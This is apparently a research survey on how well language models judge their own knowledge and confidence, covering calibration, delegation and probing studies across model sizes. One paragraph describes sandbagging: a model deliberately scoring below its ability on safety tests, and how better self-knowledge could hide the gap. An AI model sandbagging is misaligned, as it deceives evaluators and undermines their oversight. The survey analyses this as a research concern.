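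Each model's P(IK) was slightly higher on questions that only it could answer than on questions that only the other model could answer. Model A averaged 46% on its own questions and 41% on Model B's, while Model B averaged 48% on its own and 41% on Model A's. P(IK) therefore partly reflects what the particular model can answer, but a model that predicted this well would have shown a far larger gap.

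The team also trained each model to predict the other's successes. Model B predicted its own successes better than Model A predicted them, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.85. Both models scored 0.86 on Model A's successes, so Model A had no advantage in predicting its own.

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, applied a similar idea to 21 open-weight models not trained for the task. They asked the models, for example, which of two sentences was grammatical, and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. If a model's replies draw on its own knowledge, they should match its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model. Song and colleagues found no evidence of this, although the replies were often correct. Their tests covered only grammar and word prediction, so a model might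 still have better access to its memory for facts.

For many uses, it hardly matters whether a model judges its own knowledge or only how hard a question is in general. If it passes hard questions to a person, and those are the ones it gets wrong, the user is well served. The distinction matters when a model's abilities are unusual. A small model with extra medical training may answer medical questions that most models of its size get wrong. If it judged only by general difficulty, it would hand off questions it could answer.

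### Impossible questions and invented diaries

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin et al., 2023) tested 20 models on 1,032 unanswerable questions and 2,337 answerable ones. Larger models were better at identifying the unanswerable questions. GPT-4 reached an F1 score of 75, compared with 85 for people and 47 for labeling every question unanswerable.

These results are only weak evidence of what a model knows about itself, because the unanswerable questions are ones that nobody can answer. Many are philosophical, speculative or matters of taste, and a model can recognise them by type without checking whether it knows the answer. Kamiński and colleagues found that much the same can be done using word counts alone.

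In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (2024), Prato, Huang and colleagues came closer to testing self-knowledge. They trained models on diary entries by invented people, then asked the models to reproduce everything a given person had written. A model that had learned four entries by one person should reproduce four and stop. Stopping after three would mean it underestimated how much it knew, and adding a fifth would mean it overestimated.

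Every kind of model the researchers tested could do this once it was large enough, but the size required differed between designs. The setting was more controlled than ordinary knowledge, because the researchers knew exactly what each model had learned about each person. The model also had to recall a list instead of judging whether it could solve a problem. Still, the result shows that a model can keep track of how much it has learned about a subject, and that some models are too small to do it.

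### Predicting success on programming tasks

Later tests put the question to chat models directly and found a much weaker effect of size. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks. The prompt told them to reply with only a percentage and not to solve the task yet, and warned that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. The models attempted the tasks in a separate run.

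All the models were overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. The researchers ranked the models in each family by their average score on four benchmarks, one of which supplied these Python tasks. Discrimination showed no upward trend among the Llama or GPT models. Only the Claude models improved as they became more capable, with rising AUROC and falling overconfidence.

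The Claude trend started low. Most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models, so the improvement may just have been catching up. The trend also spans several releases whose sizes Anthropic doesn't publish, and changes in training could explain it as easily as larger model size.

The researchers turned off reasoning for this test, because a reasoning model could have solved the task before predicting whether it could. The results therefore show how well the models judge a task before working on it. That judgment is useful for deciding whether to start a task, but the models might judge more accurately after a few minutes' work.

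The next test therefore used longer tasks. Ten models tried to fix problems in real software projects, using up to 70 tool calls on each, and estimated their chance of success again after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten at these tasks, became much less overconfident. Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task.

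As the Sonnet models worked, their ability to tell success from failure first improved and then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they eventually solved, which at first separated those tasks from the others, but then it slowly rose on the failures too. Most of the OpenAI models got better at telling success from failure as they worked, but reasoning models did no better than the rest. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at it after finishing than after their first step.

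Newer models were also overconfident in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (February 2026), which tested them on 100 harder software tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted a 73% success rate for its finished work, but the real rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had similar gaps. Confidence dropped when the models reviewed partly finished work, but it dropped equally for work that would succeed and work that would fail. Overconfidence also extends beyond programming. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found it on average across a range of tasks.

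Few studies compare language models with people. Barkan and colleagues cite work by Trent Cash and others in which models predicted their own success at trivia and at interpreting drawings about as well as people predicted theirs, or better. Nobody has run the same comparison on the long programming tasks, where it would be expensive.

### Learning from failure

An overconfident model might correct itself once it sees its results. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering each model nine programming contracts in a row, which it could accept or decline. It earned a dollar if it accepted and succeeded, lost a dollar if it accepted and failed, and saw the outcome before the next offer. Half of the contracts were for tasks the model could solve, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average, while perfect judgement would earn 50 cents per offer.

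Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted most of the early contracts but only about half from the fifth onwards, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made almost nothing. Sonnet 3.5's AUROC stayed level, so it had not become better at telling which tasks it could solve. Its profits rose because it raised its threshold for accepting a contract. For example, a model that accepts half of the contracts and succeeds at 70% of those earns 20 cents per offer, but with the same judgement it would earn nothing if it accepted them all.

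More capable models generally learned more from their results, while several of the smaller models got worse with experience at telling tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. There were exceptions, such as Claude Opus 4, which did worse than every Sonnet model. Every model still predicted success more than half the time, even after failing about half the tasks it had tried.

This test is unusually good for comparing the models in the original group, because they all faced the same division between possible and impossible tasks. Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 tasks that every one of those models had solved and 193 that every one had failed. The drawback is that a model could do very well by recognising tasks that are hard for models in general, without knowing anything particular about its own abilities.

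The models' choices mostly fitted their stated chances of success. For a given level of earnings, each model tended to accept a contract if its estimate was above some threshold and decline it if the estimate was below. Ghosh and colleagues found almost no such link in much smaller Qwen2.5 models, which may mean that larger models are more consistent. But Ghosh and colleagues asked for ratings and choices in separate prompts, while here the model wrote its decision immediately after its estimate, which makes consistency easier.

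Barkan and colleagues also point out that self-knowledge matters for safety tests, because a model might deliberately score below its real ability to hide what it can do, a tactic known as sandbagging. To hit a chosen score, the model has to know which questions it can answer. Suppose it aims for 50 out of 100, so it fails 50 questions on purpose and expects to get the rest right. If it solves only 35 of them, it scores lower than it intended, and the gap could reveal the sandbagging. Better self-knowledge would remove this clue, so it is not purely a gain for safety.

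### Solve it or hand it over

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) compares four models of different sizes from one family. Before answering a question, each model had to choose between solving it and delegating it to a stronger system. The maths test had 490 problems, from school exercises to a hard American competition, and the science test had 700 multiple-choice questions.

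The table gives the models' macro F1 before any training for this task. Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for choosing to solve and one for choosing to delegate.

| Model | Maths | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.67 | 0.54 |

An eightfold increase in size made no difference to the Qwen3 models' scores, which are also close to what a model could get without reading the problems. For a model that can solve 80% of the problems, always choosing to solve gives a macro F1 of 0.44. Delegating a random 20% of the problems, which requires knowing only the overall success rate, would give 0.50.

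The Qwen3 models score so low mainly because they attempted almost every problem instead of delegating. This left the researchers almost no delegated problems to compare with the others, so the flat scores don't show that discrimination stays the same as models grow. The two OLMo2 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, delegated more readily than Qwen3, so their decisions could be more informative. The larger OLMo2 model did worse than the smaller one on maths and about the same on science.

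Yang and colleagues also tested models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 families on the maths problems. Every model chose to solve more problems than it got right. That comparison covers only totals, so it doesn't show whether the models delegated the right problems.

### What happens when each model sets its own test

In this test, whether a model should solve a question or delegate it depends on the model's own ability. Yang and colleagues had each model attempt every question five times. They counted a maths problem as solvable if at least one attempt was right. A science question needed at least three right attempts, because those questions are multiple choice and easier to guess. A stronger model should therefore delegate fewer questions.

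The score can rise with model size even when the model's judgement hasn't changed. On 722 Python problems, the untrained 1.7B and 4B models chose "solve" essentially every time, and scored 0.36 and 0.41 respectively. The 4B model's verdicts contained no more information, but it solved more problems, so "solve" was correct more often.

Labels of this kind can also make the test easier for a weak model. Suppose one model solves nearly all the school exercises and none of the competition problems, while another also solves half of the competition problems. The first model can choose almost perfectly by recognising where a problem comes from, while the second has to judge competition problems one by one. This may partly explain why the OLMo2 models, which are probably weaker at maths than most of the Qwen3 models, did better at assessing themselves.

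The maths results also depend on a generous rule, which counts "solve" as the correct choice if the model gets the problem right at least once in five attempts. A model that solves a problem only one time in five has a 67% chance of doing so, although a user who asked once would probably get a wrong answer. A stricter rule would make "delegate" the correct choice for more problems, and the Qwen3 models would look even more overconfident.

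Using the same labels for all models would avoid some of these problems, but a model that can solve a problem labeled too hard would lose credit for saying so. The contract test by Barkan and colleagues avoids this by using only tasks on which the models agree, but that excludes the borderline tasks where self-knowledge matters most.

### Doubt that rarely reaches the verdict

Before Yang and colleagues trained them, the Qwen3 models had more information about their limits than their single verdicts showed. At that stage, each model gave 16 verdicts of "solve" or "delegate" on each of 2,260 maths problems. The 1.7B model gave both verdicts on 24% of the problems, and the 14B model on only 7%.

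These mixed verdicts were linked to failure at every model size. Each Qwen3 model had failed all five attempts on 62% to 70% of the problems where it gave mixed verdicts, compared with 20% to 34% of all the problems. The larger models gave mixed verdicts less often, so a user who asked only once would see even less of their uncertainty. Training can teach models to act on this uncertainty, and it raised the scores of all six models in the table.

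A model's attempt at a problem is better evidence of whether it can solve the problem than the question alone. Yang and colleagues compared several methods that need no training, using Qwen3-4B on the maths problems. Methods that used only the question reached a macro F1 of at most 0.57. A method based on the lowest token probability in one written answer reached 0.76, and one based on agreement among five answers reached 0.78. The difference is large enough that, where an attempt is practical, a developer should probably let the model make one before deciding whether to trust it.

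### Reading confidence from what models delegate

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) also used delegation, but to avoid relying on what models say about themselves. The method comes from research on animals, which can't report their confidence but can decline a difficult test. A model first answers a set of questions, which shows what it knows. It then plays a game in which it can answer each question or pass it to a teammate. If it has some sense of its own knowledge, it should pass the questions it got wrong more often than the ones it got right.

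Leading models released since early 2024 were increasingly good at judging what they knew, but the ability was coarse and depended on the type of task. Models of similar general ability also differed in how well they did this, which suggests that post-training plays a part.

The improvement over time seems to conflict with Barkan and colleagues' finding of no general trend. The tasks may explain some of the difference. Ackerman used factual and reasoning questions with short answers, and a model can often tell immediately whether it remembers a fact. But a model may fail a familiar-looking programming task because of one detail in a test it hasn't seen.

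A follow-up report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, confirmed that recent models can use their confidence to decide when to delegate. Results depended on whether questions were multiple choice or required a short answer, partly because models differ in how readily they delegate, regardless of how well they can tell what they know from what they don't. Models had limited success on a new test of whether they could anticipate their own answers, and all but one may have relied on some other strategy. A model can therefore have a useful sense of whether it will be right without knowing what it will say.

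### Whether small models have the easier job

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that a small model may find it easier to know its limits. In an example that OpenAI published with the paper, a small model that knows no Māori can say "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model that knows some Māori has to work out how confident to be.

If a model can answer 2 out of 100 Māori questions, it will judge 98 of them correctly by always saying that it doesn't know. If it can answer 50, the same policy is wrong half of the time, and the model can do better only by judging each question individually. A model that knows little can therefore score well without this ability on measures that reward a correct verdict on each question, but not on AUROC, which gives no credit for the same answer every time.

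In Kadavath and colleagues' coding results, Brier scores didn't improve with model size. The smallest models almost never wrote working code, so they could earn a good Brier score by predicting failure every time. But larger models were better judges of their own answers when measured by how much selecting answers with P(True) improved accuracy.

Small models don't necessarily benefit from having the easier job, though. Qwen3-1.7B chose to solve nearly every problem, and Gemma3-1B was almost certain of its science answers, most of which were wrong. Gemma would have done better by saying "I don't know", but an easy policy helps only if training has taught the model to use it.

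The Māori example is also a special case, because the small model knows nothing about the subject. On most subjects, even a small model knows some things and not others. It may know the capital of France but not of Burkina Faso, and be unreliable on the capitals of moderately well-known countries. A larger model will be reliable on capitals but know only some mayors of small towns. As models grow, the subjects they know only in part change, and on those subjects a model of either size may struggle to judge whether it can answer a given question.

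## Does stated confidence improve with size, or only accuracy?

Among small models, greater size mostly improves accuracy rather than stated confidence. A larger model usually has a lower calibration error than a smaller one from the same family because it states much the same confidence but gets more answers right. Larger models are sometimes better at giving their wrong answers lower confidence, but the gain is modest and depends on the family, the test and the prompt. The strongest recent models vary their confidence more, although accuracy still explains much of the difference between their scores.

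### Eleven models, one level of confidence

In August 2026, Shen tested eleven instruction-tuned models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The models answered 1,271 multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and 617 from TruthfulQA, where common misconceptions lead to wrong answers. For each question, the model gave the letter of its answer and stated its confidence as a whole number.

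The table shows the Qwen2.5 results on ARC-Challenge. The last column, which is not from the study, gives the ECE of a hypothetical model that has the same accuracy but states 85% confidence in every answer.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | ECE | ECE if confidence were always 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33.7 | 0.522 | 0.497 | 0.513 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66.5 | 0.492 | 0.210 | 0.185 |
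| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.0 | 0.554 | 0.229 | 0.100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.9 | 0.579 | 0.043 | 0.029 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.8 | 0.655 | 0.023 | 0.068 |

Shen concludes that calibration improved with size because accuracy rose towards a fixed level of confidence. The 14B model's ECE was about a twentieth of the 0.5B model's, but the median confidence was between 80% and 100% for all eleven models on both tests.

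The imaginary model's answers all fall into one group, so its ECE is the gap between 85% and its accuracy. The gap is 51 points when it gets a third of the questions right and 3 points when it gets 88% right. Its AUROC stays at 0.5, like that of Model B earlier, because its confidence never distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Its ECE still falls almost as far as that of the real models.

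The real models' confidence changed a little. A model's average confidence can't differ from its accuracy by more than its ECE, so the 14B model's average was between about 90% and 94%. The 0.5B model was probably overconfident at every confidence level, which would put its average at about 83%. If so, confidence rose by roughly ten points between the two models, while accuracy rose by 58 points. The 3B model is the exception to the downward trend in ECE, probably because it stated even higher confidence than the models closest to it in size, about 98% on average.

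Other small models also state high confidence almost all the time. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested seven models, and six of them stated at least 95% confidence on more than 87% of the questions for which they gave a readable number. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that three newer models, including Qwen3-8B, stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of replies. These models mostly stated a few high values, even when they were wrong. Instruction tuning may be partly responsible, since Sanz-Guerrero (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, reports a gap in calibration between base and instruction-tuned models.

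### Easy questions and hard questions

If confidence is nearly fixed, changing the difficulty of the questions should affect calibration as much as changing the size of the model. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3-70B on science questions at several levels. On college biology, the model was right 90% of the time and had an ECE of 0.014. On expert chemistry, it was right 31% of the time and had an ECE of 0.507, slightly higher than the 0.5B model's in Shen's test. Judging from these figures, its average confidence dropped by only about ten points between the two subjects.

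Picture quality can have the same effect. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports that models answering questions about images had an ECE of roughly 0.02 to 0.12 in most conditions, but 0.650 in one low-light condition. On clean images, one model's stated confidence was so uniform that its AUROC was 0.49. An internal signal for the same answers reached 0.92, but a chart of confidence against accuracy could not show this difference.

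A fixed level of confidence may also explain a reported difference between small and large models. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Overconfidence in Large Language Models*, found that small models were overconfident at every level of difficulty, while larger models were overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be. A model that always states 85% confidence could show the larger models' pattern without any sense of difficulty, because it is overconfident wherever its accuracy is below 85% and underconfident wherever it is above. A small model that always states 85% may be overconfident throughout because its accuracy never reaches that level, even on easy tasks.

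Michael and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same questions, so their results are a good check on this. The figures are percentages.

| Test | 8B: confidence | 8B: accuracy | 70B: confidence | 70B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science trivia | 94.5 | 91.1 | 94.7 | 95.4 |
| SAT reading questions | 85.5 | 83.8 | 85.8 | 91.9 |
| True/false trivia | 86.0 | 69.3 | 90.6 | 78.6 |
| LSAT logic questions | 88.8 | 33.7 | 89.5 | 38.4 |

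The 8B model was overconfident on all four tests, while the 70B model was underconfident on the first two. Their average confidence on those two tests differed by less than half a point, so the 70B model was underconfident only because it got more answers right. On the SAT questions, its ECE was only slightly lower than the 8B model's (0.10 versus 0.12).

Michael and colleagues also built a test that let them change the difficulty alone. A model reads a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at which the person will die, and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the real chance. The eleven models' average confidence was 34% for the one-year range, where the real chance was 10%, and 81% for the twenty-year range, where the real chance was 92%.

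One study measured how quickly overconfidence grew as questions got harder. A slope of 0 means confidence followed difficulty exactly, and a slope near 1 means it hardly responded. Llama 8B had a slope of 0.94 and Llama 70B had 0.87, so nearly nine times as many parameters made little difference. The five models marketed as reasoning models averaged 0.17. Three of them often seemed to remember the actual life tables, which would make the test much easier. Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no sign of this and still had a slope of 0.18, so memory can't account for the whole improvement. The reasoning models also differ from the Llamas in age and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

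### Whether larger models rank their answers better

In Shen's table, AUROC rises from 0.522 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.655 in the largest. That rise is too large to be chance with 1,271 questions, and a model that stated the same confidence every time could not produce it. But the gain in discrimination is small given that accuracy nearly tripled.

Shen shuffled the answer options in TruthfulQA before using it to check this trend, because the correct answer came first in all 817 questions of the multiple-choice version in the study. A model that always replied "A" would have scored 100%, and shuffling cut that score to 24.8%. Without shuffling, a weak model that tended to choose the first option would have looked accurate, and its high confidence would have seemed justified. Any study that scored answers by letter on the unshuffled version may have overrated such models.

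On the shuffled questions, the Qwen2.5 models again improved with size, from an AUROC of 0.477 to 0.629. The pattern was less regular in the other two families.

| Model | ARC accuracy (%) | ARC AUROC | TruthfulQA accuracy (%) | TruthfulQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.4 | 0.531 | 24.8 | 0.503 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.5 | 0.533 | 41.6 | 0.468 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8 | 0.538 | 50.7 | 0.519 |
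| Gemma 3 1B | 25.5 | 0.516 | 23.7 | 0.489 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.6 | 0.544 | 41.2 | 0.527 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.2 | 0.509 | 67.1 | 0.640 |

The Llama models gained almost nothing. Gemma 12B answered 89% of the science questions correctly, but rechecking its least confident answers would have found few more mistakes than rechecking answers at random. On TruthfulQA, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as Qwen 14B's did, so this ability depended on the test as well as on the model.

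The benefit of size may also depend on the prompt. Shen repeated TruthfulQA with a reworded prompt on Gemma 1B, Llama 8B and Qwen 14B, and all three had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.58. Shen reasonably cites this as evidence that weak discrimination is not caused by one particular prompt. But the 14B model's lead over the 1B model also shrank, from 0.14 to at most 0.04.

Results from reasoning models are mixed. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports results for three Qwen3 models on maths problems, before any further training. Accuracy rose from 27% at 1.7 billion parameters to 43% at 4 billion and 44% at 8 billion, while AUROC fell from 0.69 to 0.64 and then stayed the same. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) found that the AUROC of stated confidence generally improved with size among reasoning models from 4 billion to 120 billion parameters. That range is much wider, but its largest model, OpenAI's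 gpt-oss-120B, is from a different family.

*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) reports that a model's estimate of difficulty predicts another model's success about as well as it predicts the model's own. Even a clear rise in AUROC therefore would not show that a model had learned about its own abilities in particular.

### What rescaling can and cannot repair

Rescaling easily corrects this kind of overconfidence on average, as it did for Gemma 1B earlier. Suppose answers with 95% confidence are right 70% of the time and answers with 90% confidence are right 55% of the time. A developer can replace 95% with 70% and 90% with 55%, and the stated confidence will then match the accuracy.

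However, accepting answers with a new score of at least 70 accepts exactly the same answers as the old cutoff of 95. Shen proves that if a correction keeps the answers in the same order, it doesn't change the error rate at any given share of questions answered. To rank the answers better, the developer needs new information, such as whether the model gives the same answer when asked several times.

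Some corrections can't even make average confidence match accuracy. Temperature scaling, a common method, converts confidence to log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of being right, and divides by a constant *T*. A confidence of 90% has log-odds of 2.2. Dividing by 100 gives 0.022, which converts back to 50.5%, and no larger value of *T* will bring it below 50%. Qwen2.5-0.5B was right on 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions, so if all its confidence starts above 50%, its ECE must stay above 0.276. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.283. Platt scaling, which can also add or subtract a constant, reduced it to 0.060.

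Shen then asked when such a model could safely answer by itself. Under the proposed rule, the model answers if its corrected confidence reaches a threshold. Otherwise, it passes the question to a person. Shen certified a threshold only if results on 200 labelled questions gave 95% confidence that at most 20% of the model's answers would be wrong. The calculation includes a penalty for choosing the best of many possible thresholds.

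Only three of the 22 combinations of model and test received a certificate. The last column gives the error rate each model would have had if it had answered every question.

| Model and test | Questions answered (%) | Wrong among those answered (%) | Wrong if it answered everything (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 93.3 | 10.8 | 12.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 99.8 | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6 | 14.2 | 21.5 |

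In the first two cases, the models qualified because they were accurate, and their confidence contributed little. Confidence helped much only on TruthfulQA, where the model had to give up more than half of the questions. In one example, the 14B model stated 90% confidence in a wrong answer to a legal question about domestic violence. The correction lowered this to 69.6%, just under the 70.2% threshold, so the rule passed the question to a person.

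The failures are partly due to the small number of labelled questions. The models used about 20 different confidence values on average, which gives about 20 possible thresholds. With that many thresholds, a model that answered all 200 questions could make at most about 24 mistakes and still qualify. Gemma 12B was wrong on 10.8% of the science questions, so it would typically make about 22 mistakes and could have missed a certificate through slightly bad luck. At a limit of 10% wrong, a model could make only about 8 mistakes, and no model qualified. Qwen 14B would typically make 16, but it would probably have qualified with more labelled questions, because its true error rate seems to be below 10%.

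A certificate also applies only to the kind of question used to obtain it. Shen applied thresholds chosen on ARC to TruthfulQA for five of the larger models, and all five exceeded the 20% error limit. Llama 8B answered 96% of the questions and got about half of them wrong. Temperature scaling fitted separately to each test reduced Gemma 12B's error rate from about 33% to 21%, but the model then answered only a third of the questions. It didn't help Llama 8B, whose confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones on that test.

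### Whether the strongest models are different

Larger commercial models showed the same fixed confidence until fairly recently. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 10,000 reasoning questions generated from facts in Wikipedia, so that the models were unlikely to have seen the questions in training. GPT-3.5 answered 35% correctly with an average confidence of 94%, GPT-4o answered 63% correctly with 94% confidence, and o1 answered 73% correctly with 95% confidence. People answered 66% of a subset correctly and stated 70% confidence.

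The stronger models' confidence was more informative, though. When GPT-4o's confidence was 10 points lower, it was right about 26 points less often. For GPT-3.5 the difference was 14 points. Sun and colleagues see the steeper slope as a worse bias, because it means overconfidence grows quickly as confidence falls. But it also means a small drop in a stronger model's confidence is a more useful warning. Confidence was still a weak predictor, explaining only 7% of the variation in whether GPT-4o was right, compared with 1% for GPT-3.5. It explained 8% for Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model than GPT-4o, so size alone doesn't determine how well confidence predicts accuracy.

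Newer models do better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 15 configurations of leading models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. A quarter need spatial reasoning, a quarter need precise calculation, and a quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest ask for facts that are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times.

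The main measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. A model that guessed among four options and stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that the larger model in each generation had the better score. But GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting scored 0.141, worse than GPT-5 Mini (0.131) and GPT-5 Nano (0.133).

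The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so a larger model can score better without being better at judging its answers. One way to remove that advantage is to compare each model with an imaginary one that has the same accuracy *a* and always states *a* as its confidence. The imaginary model's Brier score is *a*(1 − *a*). The last column below, which is not in the study, gives the real model's improvement on that score. A negative number means the real model would have scored better by stating *a* every time.

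| Model | Accuracy (%) | Brier score | Improvement on a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 0.103 | 0.079 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0 | 0.145 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7 | 0.103 | 0.040 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3 | 0.367 | −0.120 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4 | 0.213 | −0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6 | 0.227 | 0.012 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6 | 0.117 | 0.062 |
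| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1 | 0.131 | 0.070 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5 | 0.133 | 0.075 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5 | 0.105 | 0.103 |

Opus 4.6 beats Sonnet 4.6 by 0.042 on the Brier score, but by only 0.010 after adjusting for accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro is far ahead of Flash-Lite on both measures, while the two Gemini 2.5 models are about equal after the adjustment. The human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, improved on a constant confidence level more than any of the models did.

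The smaller GPT-5 models seem to do better, but this comes from how missing answers were scored. Nano gave no usable answer in 19% of its attempts, often because it refused to quote copyrighted books. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored each of these as a random choice with 25% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated. Without those attempts, the improvement would be about 0.054 for GPT-5, 0.045 for Mini and 0.034 for Nano. The larger models then improve more, but the gap between GPT-5 and Nano is about as large as the variation in Nano's Brier score between runs.

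The strongest models no longer state the same confidence for every answer. Opus 4.6 used the full range, and it was right more often when its confidence was higher. Flash-Lite mostly stated either about 25% or more than 80%, with little relation to whether it was right. The mixture of questions contributes to the variety in stated confidence, because a model can score well by recognising the unknowable ones and stating 25%. A test with only ordinary questions might show less variety.

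Asking models for a range instead of a percentage reveals much more overconfidence. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models to estimate 400 statistics, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious. For each statistic, the models had to give a range with a 95% chance of containing the true value. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning setting.

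Larger models did better on this test. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.2's did so 20.0% of the time, compared with 14.8% for its smaller counterpart. But Opus's estimates were much closer to the true value, with a typical error of about 23% compared with about 90% for Haiku. So even if Opus had no better sense of its own uncertainty, ranges of the same relative width would have contained the true value far more often for Opus than for Haiku. More reasoning made the ranges wider on average but didn't reliably make them more likely to contain the true value.

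Hobor and colleagues brought most of the results close to 95% by using some of the questions to calculate how much to stretch each model's ranges. Like Shen's corrections, this fixes the average but doesn't show which estimates are bad, because it stretches every range within a group of questions by the same factor.

In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of success before starting tasks in a computer terminal. GLM-5.2, a frontier model, overestimated it by 13 percentage points, compared with 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B, which both have 9 billion parameters. On a harder set of tasks, all three lowered their estimates, but by less than their success rates fell. The overestimates of the two small models differ by more than those of Tmax-9B and GLM-5.2, even though the small models are the same size.

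## Do small models lack the knowledge, or fail to follow the instruction?

A small model may hold information about whether it can answer a question, even if its reports about this are useless. Xie and colleagues found signs of this in Llama 3.2 1B. Its yes/no replies were no better than chance, but classifiers that read its activations judged well whether it had enough information. Developers need to know which problem they have, because a clearer prompt can help a model that misunderstood the request but not one that can't make the judgement.

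There is good evidence that models with about 7 billion parameters or more leave information they have out of their replies. The evidence is much weaker for models with about 1 billion parameters, which may have little information about whether their own answers are right.

### Four causes of a bad report

In that test, the model had to reply with only a bracketed yes or no. It could fail in at least four ways.

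| Cause | Example | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the request | The model judges whether the text is on the right subject, or tries to answer the question | New wording or solved examples help a lot |
| Failing at the format | The model writes a paragraph instead of one bracketed word | Many replies are unusable, but the usable ones are informative |
| Leaning towards one reply | The model says yes to nearly everything | Replies barely vary, but the probability of yes is still higher for sufficient texts |
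| No usable signal | The model's activations don't reflect whether the text is sufficient | No wording, format or cut-off helps, and probes fail too |

A model can have several of these problems at once. Format failure probably wasn't Llama 1B's main problem in this test, because it lost over a third of its right answers by stopping early, and it could stop only by writing yes in the required form. After a malformed reply, it would presumably have kept reading.

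### What the probes found

Xie and colleagues looked for the missing information in the models' attention heads, components that pick out relevant parts of the earlier text and pass them on. Even Llama 1B has hundreds of them. At each step, a head outputs a list of numbers, *x*. The team fitted a list of weights, *θ*, so that the weighted sum of those numbers predicted whether the text so far was sufficient:

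*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*θ*·*x*))

The formula turns the sum into a probability. The team fitted one such probe to each head and kept the five heads whose probes scored best, most of which were in the middle layers. They then trained several small classifiers on those heads and averaged the best four.

| Model | F1 of the model's replies | F1 of the probes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.6 | 88.3 |
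| Ministral 8B | 69.7 | 89.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.3 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.1 | 91.1 |

From the smallest model to the largest, scores rose 30 points for the replies and 3 points for the probes. The probes also gave better stopping points. Llama 1B answered 13.9% of the short-text questions correctly when a probe set the stopping point, compared with 8.9% when it stopped at its own "yes". For Llama 70B the results were nearly equal, at 59.5% with the probe and 59.1% with the model's own replies.

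The comparison between the probes and the prompted models is uneven, so it does not show that all four models judge sufficiency about equally well and differ only in how well they report it. The probes learned from thousands of labelled steps, while the models got one prompt and no examples. Training also gave the probes a well-placed cut-off, which can raise F1 a great deal without improving judgement.

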